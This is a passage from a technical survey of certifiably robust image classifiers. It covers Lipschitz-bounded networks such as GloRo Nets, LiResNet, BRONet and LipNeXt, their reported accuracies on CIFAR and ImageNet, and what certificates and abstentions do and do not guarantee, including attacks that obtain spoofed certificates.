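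*LiST* (2026) notes that true robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack, which therefore limits what any certificate could add. For the GloRo Nets of 2021, the gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack were as follows.

| Dataset and radius | VRA | Accuracy under attack | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% | 97.8% | 2.1 points |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 62.8% | 81.9% | 19.1 points |
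| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 58.4% | 69.2% | 10.8 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 22.4% | 32.3% | 9.9 points |

On CIFAR-10, an exact global constant could close about half of the gap. That would leave about five points for local bounds and methods that handle corners better, though the true remaining gap may be smaller because the attack can miss harmful changes. On MNIST at the larger radius, the lower bound was already 83% of the upper bound, so a tighter global bound would probably close only a small part of the 19-point gap. Local bounds may help more there.

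A network can also be trained with local bounds from the start. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first compute the range of values that each neuron can receive when the image changes by at most ε. If a ReLU's input is never positive in that range, its output stays at zero, so they can delete the matching row of the weight matrix before it and the matching column of the one after it. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the resulting bound is never larger than the global product.

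In the earlier example, the first layer doubles the first number, the second layer triples the second number, and the product bound is 6. If there are ReLUs between the layers and the second ReLU outputs zero throughout the ball, only the first number affects the output, and the local bound is 2.

To create more such neurons, Huang and colleagues also gave each activation an upper limit that the network learns, so that a neuron can get stuck at the top of its range as well. They could then delete more than 45% of rows and columns. On CIFAR-10, their networks reached a verified-robust accuracy of 60.7% with MinMax and 54.3% with ReLU, compared with 58.4% and 51.0% for the GloRo Nets of 2021. Hu and colleagues later got 60.0% from a GloRo Net with the original MinMax design, so the advantage of local bounds with MinMax may be less than one percentage point. Local bounds also have to be computed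 separately for every image.

Another approach is to tighten the global bound. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) introduced LipLT, a differentiable bound that is provably tighter than the product of the layers' norms. The paper lists its use of global constants as a limitation, and notes that computing a bound for each pair of classes is slow when the network is very deep or has many classes.

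Leino and colleagues suggested using slower certification methods as a fallback when the global bound is not enough. A system could run the GloRo Net on every image and pass only those that receive ⊥ to a slower certifier. If that certifier is sound and tests the same underlying model at the same radius, the combined system is still globally robust, because the midpoint argument works with any sound test. On CIFAR-10, the slower certifier would check between 18.6% and 41.6% of the test images and need to support MinMax activations.

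## Residual networks and the step to ImageNet

The GloRo Nets of 2021 were small, with eight or ten layers and about 2 million parameters. Leino's experiments on artificial data suggested that a network needs more capacity for tight certificates than for the decision boundary alone. Hu and colleagues also cite a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke that supports this. It implies that a smooth boundary takes about d times as many parameters as a jagged one, where d is the number of input values (150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image). Adding layers is the obvious way to increase capacity, but in certified networks it soon stopped raising verified-robust accuracy (VRA) and then began to lower it.

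### Why depth did not help at first

Deep networks usually rely on residual connections. A residual block adds its input to the output of a small network g, called the residual branch:

r(x) = x + g(x).

The branch usually has two or three convolutional layers with activations between them. Because x passes straight through, the training signal reaches the early layers without fading, and a block can leave its input unchanged when changing it would not help. Residual networks, or ResNets, are more accurate than plain convolutional networks under ordinary training. Several papers found that ResNets had lower VRA than plain networks on CIFAR-10 under certified training.

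The cause is the way the Lipschitz bound treats the addition. If K_g is a bound for the branch, the triangle inequality gives

‖r(x) − r(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + K_g) · ‖x − x′‖.

This quick bound takes almost no computation, but it is exact only if the change in x and the change in g(x) point in the same direction. Suppose g(x) = −0.5x. The block then computes 0.5x, so its true factor is 0.5, but the quick bound is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Over 12 such blocks, the bound grows to 1.5¹² ≈ 130 while the true factor falls to about 0.0002, which makes the certified radius more than 500,000 times too small.

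In real networks, a branch's output does not change in exactly the opposite direction to its input. Hu and colleagues point out that random directions in high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If the two changes were always perpendicular and K_g were 0.5, each block would stretch distances by √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12. Twelve blocks would stretch them by a factor of about 3.8, but the bound would still be 130.

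The quick bound also never falls below 1. To keep it from more than doubling, K_g must stay below 0.06 in every block over 12 blocks, and below 0.04 over 18. Shrinking a later layer does not compensate, because it shrinks the margins too. Training against this bound therefore pushes every branch towards contributing nothing, and each added block requires a smaller K_g in the others.

### A residual block with one convolution

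Hu and colleagues removed the nonlinearity from the branch. Their block is

r(x) = x + Conv(x),

and a MinMax activation follows the block instead of sitting inside it. They called the resulting network LiResNet, short for Linear ResNet.

A convolution computes each output value as a weighted sum of nearby input values, using the same weights, called the kernel, at every position. Adding the input back to the output only adds 1 to the weight on the input value at the same position. For example, on a single row of numbers, the kernel (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) weights the left neighbour, the value itself and the right neighbour. Adding the input back changes the kernel to (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), so an ordinary convolution with this new kernel computes the whole block. With many channels, the central weight that connects each channel to itself increases by 1.

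Because the block is now a single linear map, power iteration can estimate its norm directly. In the example, the branch alone stretches a row of alternating signs the most, by a factor of 0.8, so the quick bound for the block is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The combined kernel stretches a constant row the most, also by a factor of 0.8, so the block's true norm is 0.8. For g(x) = −0.5x, the direct method gives exactly 0.5. Multiplying the norms of successive blocks can still give a loose bound, as in any GloRo Net, but the addition inside each block no longer loosens the bound.

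Although its blocks are linear, a LiResNet can compute exactly the same functions as a plain convolutional network of the same depth and width, because any convolution with an odd-sized kernel can be written as the identity plus another convolution. The two train differently. A LiResNet block's weights specify how it departs from the identity, so small weights leave the signal nearly unchanged, whereas small weights in a plain convolution nearly erase it.

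A LiResNet has one layer between one shortcut and the next, while an ordinary ResNet has two or three. Hu and colleagues describe this as one end of a scale. At the other end, a single block holds all the layers, and the network is effectively a plain convolutional one. Ordinary ResNets are already more restricted than plain convolutional networks, and designers accept this because the shortcuts allow far greater depth.

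Other designs keep a nonlinearity in the branch and choose the branch's weights so that the block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. One, as Brau and colleagues describe it, subtracts (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀReLU(θx + b) from x, where θ is a matrix of weights. In one dimension with θ = 1 and b = 0, this gives x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1, although adding the Lipschitz constants of the two terms would give a bound of 3. The largest networks of this family had 236 million parameters and reached a VRA of up to 65.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.4% for a LiResNet with 5 million parameters.

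### What more depth bought

To test whether the block made the difference, Hu and colleagues trained three kinds of network at three depths, all with 256 channels, the EMMA loss and a radius of 36/255. The ordinary ResNet had two convolutions per block with a MinMax between them. The table gives VRA.

| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolutional | Ordinary ResNet | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
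| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6% | 38.0% |

At 12 blocks, the plain network and LiResNet can compute the same functions, so the seven-point gap between them on CIFAR-10 comes from training, not expressiveness. The ordinary ResNet trains without trouble at any depth but does not improve with depth, as we would expect if the loss kept its residual branches close to zero.

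LiResNet's new block removed the penalty for depth, but the gain from adding blocks is modest. Tripling the number of blocks added 1.1 points on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues tested up to 36 blocks and found that VRA on CIFAR-10 levelled off at 66.9% from 30 blocks. On Tiny-ImageNet it peaked at 30.7% with 24 blocks and fell to 30.4% with 36. Widening the network worked about as well. Going from 64 to 512 channels at 12 blocks raised VRA on CIFAR-10 from 64.6% to 66.9%.

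### ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its images have 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10. Before 2023, nobody had reported a deterministic VRA on it. Hu and colleagues know of no theoretical obstacle to the other methods, so they attribute this to limited computing resources. Networks with orthogonal convolutions did not easily fit into memory at that image size, and local Lipschitz bounds took too much time and memory to compute. GloRo training avoids both problems.

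The ImageNet network first cuts the image into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, and the network has 588 channels, so this step can keep all the information in the image. The data then passes through twelve LiResNet blocks, two layers that reduce it to a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the classification layer. Training took 400 epochs on eight graphics cards.

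The network has 86 million parameters. At a radius of 36/255, it reached a clean accuracy of 45.6% and a VRA of 35.0%, averaged over three runs. It therefore outputs ⊥ on at least the 10.6% of validation images that it classifies correctly but cannot certify. If it also certified none of its wrong answers, it would reject 65% of the images.

Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. Randomized smoothing certifies a larger share of ImageNet images at the same radius, but it is so slow that papers on it usually report results for only 500 images. Those papers also often use a radius of 1, about seven times the 36/255 common in work on globally robust networks. In a 2026 comparison at a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues listed LiResNet with a clean accuracy of 18.8% and a VRA of 14.2%.

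### The cost of more classes

The number of classes seems to matter more for certified training than for ordinary training. Ordinary models reach accuracies in the high 90s on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the best LiResNet trained without generated images had a VRA of 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on CIFAR-100.

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. They shuffled the 1,000 classes once and built ten datasets from the first 100, 200 and so on up to all 1,000. They trained two LiResNets on each dataset, one with the EMMA loss at a radius of 1 and one with ordinary training. From 100 to 1,000 classes, the ordinary networks' accuracy fell by about 10 points, while the robust networks' clean accuracy and VRA each fell by about 30.

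They suggest that the drop comes from the gap that certification requires. Regions of different classes must lie at least 2ε apart, and with more classes it becomes harder to place all these gaps where there are no images. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because each added class also brings more training images that a network of limited capacity has to fit. The size of the drop may also depend on the radius, because a gap of 2 is about seven times as wide as the usual radius requires.

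The 2026 paper on LipNeXt independently found the same difficulty in a network with a billion parameters, more than ten times the size of LiResNet. At a radius of 1, the network's VRA fell from 30.0% on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes to 21.1% on all 1,000, and its clean accuracy fell from 51.7% to 40.2%.

Some of the difficulty comes from ImageNet's labels. Hu and colleagues note that some images are mislabeled and that many show several objects, only one of which counts as correct, so similar images can have different labels.

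### Attention has no Lipschitz bound

Many of the most accurate ordinary image classifiers are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and mixes the tokens using attention. Each output of attention is a weighted average of all the tokens. A softmax computes the weights from dot products between tokens and makes them add up to 1. Unlike the weights of a convolution, these weights depend on the image.

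This dependence breaks the Lipschitz property. Suppose that each token is a single number and that attention uses the raw products as scores. With the tokens 0 and 100, the first token's scores are both 0, so the first output is the average, 50. Adding 0.01 to both tokens changes the scores to about 0 and 1. The softmax then gives the second token 73% of the weight, and the output jumps to 73. An input change of 0.014 in Euclidean norm has moved the output by 23. With the tokens 0 and 1,000, a shift ten times smaller moves the output by 231. The ratio of output change to input change grows without limit as the tokens move apart, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

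Pixel values are limited, so the tokens in an actual network cannot be arbitrarily far apart and some finite bound holds. But in this example the bound grows with the square of the largest possible gap between tokens. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, causes a similar problem because it divides by the spread of the values, which can be close to zero.

Researchers have built versions of attention that have a Lipschitz constant. One version replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, but its bound worsens as the number of tokens grows. Hu and colleagues tried to certify transformers on the CIFAR datasets. They used linear residual blocks for the feed-forward parts and replaced attention with either a Lipschitz version called OLSA or a spatial MLP, which mixes the patches with fixed weights learned in training.

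| Replacement for attention | Feed-forward part | VRA, CIFAR-10 | VRA, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial MLP | linear residual | 63.3% | 36.5% |
| Spatial MLP | ordinary residual | 62.6% | 33.7% |
| OLSA | ordinary residual | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| None (LiResNet of the same depth and width) | | 66.3% | 37.8% |

The version with true attention did worst, and accuracy rose as the design came closer to a stack of fixed linear maps. Hu and colleagues attribute this to loose bounds on the Lipschitz versions of attention, whereas the norm of a convolution can be computed almost exactly.

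*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) also avoids attention. It starts from a transformer design that moves some channels of each patch to a neighbouring patch, and uses the EMMA loss for training. With 49 million parameters, it reached a VRA of 63.2% on CIFAR-10 and 28.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, below LiResNet on both. An earlier transformer with a Lipschitz form of attention had reached 33.1% and 2.3%. The LipShiFT figures call for some caution because Menon and colleagues multiply the computed Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate (the share of values that training switches off at random), which they describe as an empirical compensation. Unless the network's scores shrink by the same factor, the result is no longer a proven upper bound.

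As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

### Dense layers and generated images

With 12 blocks and 512 channels, LiResNet had stopped improving but still could not completely fit the CIFAR-10 training set. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) took this as a sign that certified networks have too little capacity. They argued that stacking more of the same block is a poor way to add capacity, because any looseness in one block's bound multiplies with that of the next. They kept the 12 convolutional blocks and tried other additions one after another, which changed the VRA as follows.

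| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with generated images, as published | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Eight dense layers added near the end | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Orthogonal weights in the layers before them | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| Orthogonal weights in the eight dense layers too | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Better generated images, and more of them | 78.1% | 50.1% |

A dense layer connects every input to every output, so it adds millions of parameters for little computation. Such layers tend to cause overfitting in an ordinary network, but the small Lipschitz bound limits this here.

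An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any length, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and it passes on changes in every direction equally. The *Recipe* network builds one by adding the identity to a freely trained matrix, then using the Cholesky decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, to make the rows perpendicular to one another and of length 1. The paper calls the result a CHORD layer. Training adjusts the free matrix, and the layer's Lipschitz constant stays at 1 at every step.

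Hu and colleagues made the dense layers orthogonal but kept the convolutions under GloRo's regularisation. They explain that power iteration needs more steps when the vector it estimates has many dimensions, as in a large dense layer, so the training signal there is less reliable. But making a convolution orthogonal requires Fourier transforms of the layer's whole input, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. With everything else equal, orthogonal dense layers reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and dense layers under GloRo regularisation 77.0%.

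Training on generated images helped more than any change to the architecture. A diffusion model, trained only on the dataset's own training images, produced new labeled images. A separate classifier scored how well each image matched its label, and the training program discarded the worst fifth. Each batch then held three generated images for every real one. On CIFAR-10, the final network reached 69.2% without generated images, almost nine points less than with the mix, and 75.4% with generated images alone. The classifier had been pretrained on 940 million other images, so the result does depend on outside data, though only for filtering.

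Hu and colleagues think the generated images help because they are easier to classify on average than real ones, not because they are better. In their view, a certified network wastes capacity on hard cases, such as outliers and images near a boundary. When these make up less of the training data, the network can use more of its capacity to widen margins elsewhere. This explanation fits the finding that networks with few spare parameters gained so much, though the experiments do not test it directly.

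On ImageNet, the *Recipe* network, trained with 2 million generated images, reached 49.0% clean accuracy and 38.3% VRA at 36/255, a VRA 3.3 points above LiResNet's. Both the layers and the data changed, so this comparison does not separate their contributions.

### Fixing the bound at 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and there is no need to estimate or reduce its bound. The usual residual connection does not preserve this property, since x + g(x) can have a constant of 2 even if g has a constant of 1. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library for such networks, therefore provides residual wrappers that keep the constant of the whole block at exactly 1. For example, a weighted average of x and g(x) is 1-Lipschitz whenever g is.

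Lai and colleagues built BRONet in 2025 from a layer whose weights are

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and V is a freely trained matrix with fewer columns than rows. The formula reverses the part of the input that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), W sends (a, b) to (−b, −a), which has the same length. The formula gives an orthogonal matrix directly, while some earlier layers approximated one in repeated steps and could end up with a constant slightly above 1. For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula separately at each frequency after a Fourier transform.

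With 86 million parameters, BRONet reached a clean accuracy of 49.3% and a VRA of 37.6% on ImageNet at 36/255. Training with 2 million generated images raised these to 52.3% and 40.7%. Lai and colleagues also trained their own version of LiResNet and changed it into BRONet one step at a time. Without generated images, their LiResNet reached a VRA of 35.3%. Their logit annealing loss added 1.3 points, simpler feature pooling added 0.5, and the orthogonal layers added the last 0.5.

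A comparison on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. Lai and colleagues kept the loss, the generated images and the rest of the network the same and changed only the convolutions. The network reached 78.1% accuracy with GloRo-style regularisation and 78.3% with their orthogonal layers. Whether a network regularises its bound or fixes it at 1 therefore seems to matter little for accuracy at this scale. Training time differed more. On the same hardware, an epoch on ImageNet took 5.3 minutes for LiResNet and 10.5 for BRONet.

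Hu and colleagues released LipNeXt in January 2026 to reduce that cost. A LipNeXt layer starts with an orthogonal matrix, and each training step multiplies it by a matrix very close to a small rotation, so it stays nearly orthogonal. Computing the exact rotation for a large matrix is slow, so the program approximates it with the first few terms of a series, which works because the steps are small. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in a plane, the shortened series stretches lengths by about one part in ten million. These errors accumulate, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch.

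LipNeXt has no convolutions in its blocks. Hu and colleagues proved that if a convolution acts on each channel separately, wraps around at the edges and preserves all distances, its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the picture and perhaps flip its sign. A kernel that averages two neighbours does not preserve distances, because it turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction, and the orthogonal matrices before and after the shift do the mixing.

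Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. Taking the absolute value of half the channels can reproduce MinMax. Rotating a pair (a, b) gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the second number and rotating back gives the larger of a and b, followed by the smaller.

These layers need only matrix multiplications and shifts, which graphics cards do quickly, so Hu and colleagues could train networks with 1 and 2 billion parameters. The larger one reached a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a VRA of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A separate network trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%. No later work appears to have reported a higher deterministic VRA on ImageNet at either radius. The table lists the results at 36/255.

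| Network | Lipschitz bound | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | regularised | 86 million | none | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| *Recipe* network, 2023 | convolutions regularised, dense layers fixed at 1 | 83 million | 2 million | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | fixed at 1 | 86 million | none | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, 2025 | fixed at 1 | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
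| LipNeXt, 2026 | fixed at 1 | 1 billion | none | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | fixed at 1 | 2 billion | none | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, and by half a point when only BRONet does. That BRONet has less than a twentieth of LipNeXt's parameters. Generated images might also raise LipNeXt's figure, since they did so on the CIFAR datasets.

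From LiResNet to the largest LipNeXt, clean accuracy rose by 11.4 points and VRA by 6.2, so the share of images the network gets right but cannot certify grew from 10.6% to 15.8%. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt abstains on almost half of the images it classifies correctly.

Adding depth remains a less effective way to increase capacity than adding width. On the 400-class subset at a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues varied the number of blocks in a network with 2,048 channels. VRA rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then leveled off at 26.8% with 128. VRA did not level off with width in the range they tried. With 32 blocks, it rose from 22.9% with 1,024 channels to 30.0% with 4,096.

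### The abstain output when the bound is fixed

A fixed bound changes little in the definition of ⊥. Using the simpler margin test, Brau and colleagues write the abstain score as

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of y_i + √2·Lε,

where j is the winning class. If L = 1, the abstain score is the runner-up's score plus a constant that is the same for every image and every network: 0.20 at a radius of 36/255 and 1.41 at a radius of 1. The tighter formula with K_ij also survives. The layers below the last contribute a factor of 1, so K_ij is simply the distance between the two classes' weight vectors, ‖w_j − w_i‖. The proofs of local and global robustness apply without change.

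⊥ loses most of its effect on training when the Lipschitz constants of the lower layers are fixed at 1, because the loss can then act only on the scores and the last layer's weight vectors. LipNeXt still uses the EMMA loss. BRONet uses logit annealing and certifies an image by dividing its margin by √2.

According to *LiST*, fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often limits what a network can express and keeps it from producing the large margins that certification needs. Rescaling the scores changes the constant but not the predictions or certified radii, so the constant's size can't cause these limits. In a network of linear layers and MinMax activations, we can even rescale each layer separately to a norm of 1, because scaling MinMax's input scales its output by the same factor.

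Two restrictions remain. An orthogonal layer cannot shrink features that the network does not need. The scores of a 1-Lipschitz network are also small, so a softmax turns them into nearly equal probabilities. Training with ordinary cross-entropy then keeps increasing margins that are already comfortable. Loss functions for these networks therefore often divide the scores by a small number, called the temperature, before the softmax. A GloRo Net does not need a temperature because training can increase its scores and its Lipschitz bound together.

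## What an abstention means and what it does not

A GloRo Net returns a class if the certified radius at the input exceeds ε, and abstains otherwise. A user can conclude less from either result than the words "certified" and "abstain" suggest.

### What a named class guarantees

When the network names a class for an image x, the underlying model F gives the same class to every image within ε of x. The proof never uses the true label, so the class may be wrong. In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns one fixed class with probability 0.75 for every input. Randomized smoothing gives every image a valid certificate of radius about 0.67σ, although the classifier ignores the image.

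In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues prove that if the network names a class for an image, that image is not an adversarial example. Let x₀ be the original image and x the version that reaches the network, which someone may have altered by at most ε. If the network names a class for x, then F gives x₀ the same class, because x₀ lies in the ball around x. The alteration therefore has not changed F's prediction.

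Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether anyone has attacked the image. This is compatible with the conclusion of Mangal and colleagues, who assume the attacker cannot move the image farther than ε. Cullen and colleagues agree that the prediction stays constant against such an attacker, but they argue that a deployed system usually can't know how far the image has moved.

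Even a bounded attacker can affect what the user sees. Suppose F misclassifies x₀ and the GloRo Net outputs ⊥ there. By changing the image by at most ε, the attacker may be able to move it far enough from the decision boundary that the network certifies the wrong class. The user then sees the mistake F was already making on x₀ instead of an abstention.

With some other certificates, an attacker can get a wrong answer certified. *PatchCensor* (2021), which defends against attackers who replace one patch of an image, takes a vote among several predictions and certifies the image if they all agree. The paper shows a real case in which the clean image got the right class without a certificate and the attacked image got a wrong class with one. This can't happen to a GloRo Net while the attacker stays within ε, because the ε-ball around the attacked image contains the original.

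### What ⊥ establishes

An output of ⊥ means either that a decision boundary lies within ε of the image or that the certified radius underestimates the distance to the nearest boundary. Leino and colleagues described ⊥ as marking a point "not locally-robust", which is true only in the first case. Mangal and colleagues state that a failed check comes with no guarantee.

An attack can sometimes show why a network abstained. The 2021 GloRo Net classified 18.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but could not certify them. Projected gradient descent found a nearby decision boundary for some of these images, which made up 7.8% of the test set. On Tiny-ImageNet, the network classified 13.1% of test images correctly without certifying them, and the attack found a nearby boundary for only 3.2% of the test set.

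An output of ⊥ does not by itself show that an image has been attacked. Any alteration within ε that changes F's prediction produces ⊥, because any class the network named would have to match F's class for the original image. But unaltered images produce ⊥ too. A standard GloRo Net that Leino and Fredrikson trained on CIFAR-100 output ⊥ on 64.0% of ordinary test images. If one image in a thousand were a successful attack of this kind and the rest were like that test set, about one in 640 of the images that receive ⊥ would be an attack, compared with one in a thousand of all images.

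### Four outcomes on a test set

When the network abstains, its underlying prediction may still be correct. The published clean accuracy, verified-robust accuracy (VRA) and rejection rate are enough to calculate how often this happens. On CIFAR-100, the underlying model was right on 47.3% of test images and the VRA was 28.1%, so 19.2% of images were classified correctly but rejected. The total rejection rate was 64.0%, so another 44.8% were classified wrongly and rejected. The remaining 7.9% received a certified wrong answer.

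The table gives the same division for the standard GloRo Nets in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, all at a radius of 0.141. EuroSAT contains 64 × 64 satellite images in ten land-use classes.

| Dataset | Certified and right | Certified and wrong | ⊥, model right | ⊥, model wrong | Accuracy when the network answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 74.9% | 4.7% | 11.3% | 9.1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 7.9% | 19.2% | 44.8% | 78% |
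| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.4% | 13.7% | 12.2% | 51.7% | 62% |

The Tiny-ImageNet row uses Leino and Fredrikson's figure of 34.6% for clean accuracy. The original paper gives 35.5%, and using that figure would move 0.9 percentage points from rejected wrong predictions to rejected correct ones.

The underlying model is wrong more often on rejected inputs than on certified ones. On CIFAR-100, it was wrong on 70% of the rejected images and 22% of the certified ones. On EuroSAT, however, it was right on more than half of the rejected images. How well abstention predicts error therefore depends on the dataset, and a user has to measure it.

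A certificate is also weak evidence of correctness on a hard dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, 38% of the certified answers were wrong. The accuracies in the last column hold only for unaltered images, because an attacker may be able to alter an image so that the network certifies a wrong answer it would otherwise have rejected.

### When every abstention should count as an error

An abstention adds nothing to a network's VRA. Two networks can each have a VRA of 50% even if one misclassifies all the remaining images and the other returns ⊥ on them.

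This way of counting suits a system that ignores ⊥ and always uses the underlying model's answer. Mangal and colleagues prove that such a system's accuracy is at least its VRA, however an attacker alters the images within ε. The proof assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that no change within ε alters an image's true label. On data like EuroSAT's test set, the system would be right on at least about 75% of images under any such attack, and on about 86% without one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a VRA measured on 10,000 random images is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with at least 95% probability.

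VRA is less suitable for an application where someone can handle the rejected images. If an abstention counts as a loss of 1, such as a person's time to look at the image, and a wrong answer as a loss of w, then on CIFAR-100 the total loss per hundred images is 52.7w for always answering and 7.9w + 64.0 for abstaining on uncertified images. Abstaining gives the lower loss if w is more than about 1.4. The threshold is about 1.2 on Tiny-ImageNet and 2.2 on EuroSAT, where more of the rejected answers would have been right. These figures assume unaltered images, but an attacker may deliberately cause abstentions.

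Mangal and colleagues give this kind of abstention as one reason to pursue certification. A system can check each prediction as it arrives and either reject the uncertified ones or send them to a person. This requires a fast test, which a global Lipschitz bound provides. Mangal and colleagues note that leading verifiers for networks trained without certification in mind could take up to five minutes per image, and even then finished on at most 80% of images for a small residual network.

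They concede that the practical impact of robustness research is unclear and that an incomplete test rejects some robust images. They answer that training can shape a network to suit the test, relying on Leino's theorem that, for well-separated data, some function exists whose Lipschitz test is exact. The networks of 2021 were far from that function, rejecting 64% of images on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The argument for abstaining at run time is therefore strongest where people can review many images, or where the classes are as easy to separate as most of EuroSAT's.

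### Inputs unlike the data

Leino and colleagues hoped that "only points off the data manifold", meaning inputs unlike real data, would receive ⊥. But the networks rejected between 20% and 64% of ordinary test images. On EuroSAT, the network rejected 39% of the highway images, almost twice the average. Leino and Fredrikson explain that many of these images show a road beside fields, houses or a river, so several labels could apply. These images are typical of the dataset, and they get ⊥ because the classes overlap.

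The hope also fails in the other direction, because the network usually assigns a class to inputs far from all the data. For example, suppose a linear classifier is trained on two points, (−1, 0) in class 1 and (1, 0) in class 2, and its scores for the two classes are −x₁/2 and x₁/2. The boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. The margin |x₁| has Lipschitz constant 1, so the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. At ε = 0.25, the network answers as follows.

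| Input | Distance from nearest training point | Certified radius | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | class 2 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | ⊥ |
| (100, 0) | 99 | 100 | class 2 |

The input farthest from the data has the largest certified radius. The network abstains only within 0.25 of the line. On a circle of radius 100 around the origin, that strip covers about 0.16% of the circumference, and the network certifies a class everywhere else on the circle.

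Networks with ReLU or MinMax activations behave similarly when the input is far from the data, because their scores consist of finitely many flat pieces. Along any straight path away from the data, the network eventually stays on one piece, where every margin either stays constant or changes at a fixed rate. Unless two leading scores rise at the same rate, the winner's lead grows until it is large enough to pass the test. Pixel values have limits, so no actual image is arbitrarily far from the data. But the definition of ⊥ does not include any measure of how familiar an image is.

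An abstention rule that does measure familiarity needs the training data or a model of it. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Balcan, Blum and colleagues use a network to turn each image into a feature vector, then find the training example with the nearest vector. If that example is within a distance τ, the classifier returns its class, and otherwise it answers "don't know". With τ = 0.5 and the two training points above, the rule would abstain on (100, 0).

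Their guarantee concerns a different attacker, who can move the feature vector any distance but only within a random set of directions. They prove that without an option to abstain, every classifier with at least two classes is vulnerable to this attacker. For at least one class, the attack succeeds on almost every example with probability nearly one half. If the rule can answer "don't know", it is provably robust when the classes are far enough apart in feature space. Lowering τ makes the rule safer but makes it abstain more often.

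### Large changes that receive certificates

An attacker who ignores the radius can search for a change to the image that makes the classifier give a wrong class a strong certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced such an attack, called the Shadow Attack. Penalties keep the change smooth across the image and limit shifts in colour, so the change looks like a faint shadow that a person hardly notices, even if its ℓ2 size is large.

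The attack was tested on randomized smoothing, averaging over 400 noisy copies of each image. Whenever the smoothed classifier gave an answer for the original image, the attack found a change that led to a wrong answer. A version that changed all three colour channels equally, and so only made pixels lighter or darker, succeeded on 98.5% of images.

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified radii on average than the originals at all four noise strengths, such as 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, the altered images had about the same radii as the originals at the weakest noise and smaller radii at the stronger levels, with 0.64 against 1.04 at σ = 1. The ImageNet attack tried only ten target classes, so a fuller search might find larger radii. Either way, a large radius is not a reliable sign that an image has not been tampered with.

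Ghiasi and colleagues call these certificates "spoofed", although they are technically correct. Each one guarantees only that a small change to the image won't alter the network's answer, and the attacker made a large change. The study did not test GloRo Nets, but their certificates have the same limitation. On CIFAR-100, the network certified wrong answers for 7.9% of unaltered images, so it has the regions of certified wrong answers that an attacker needs.

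The distance to such a region may also be too small for a person to see. If a network tested at 36/255 certifies both an original image and an altered copy but gives them different classes, then by the midpoint argument the two must be more than 0.282 apart. Brightening every colour value of a 224 × 224 photograph by a single step of 1/255 moves it by 1.52. The guarantee does not cover such a change, though the change would not necessarily alter the class.

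### Other systems that abstain

Other classifiers also decline to answer, for different reasons and with different guarantees.

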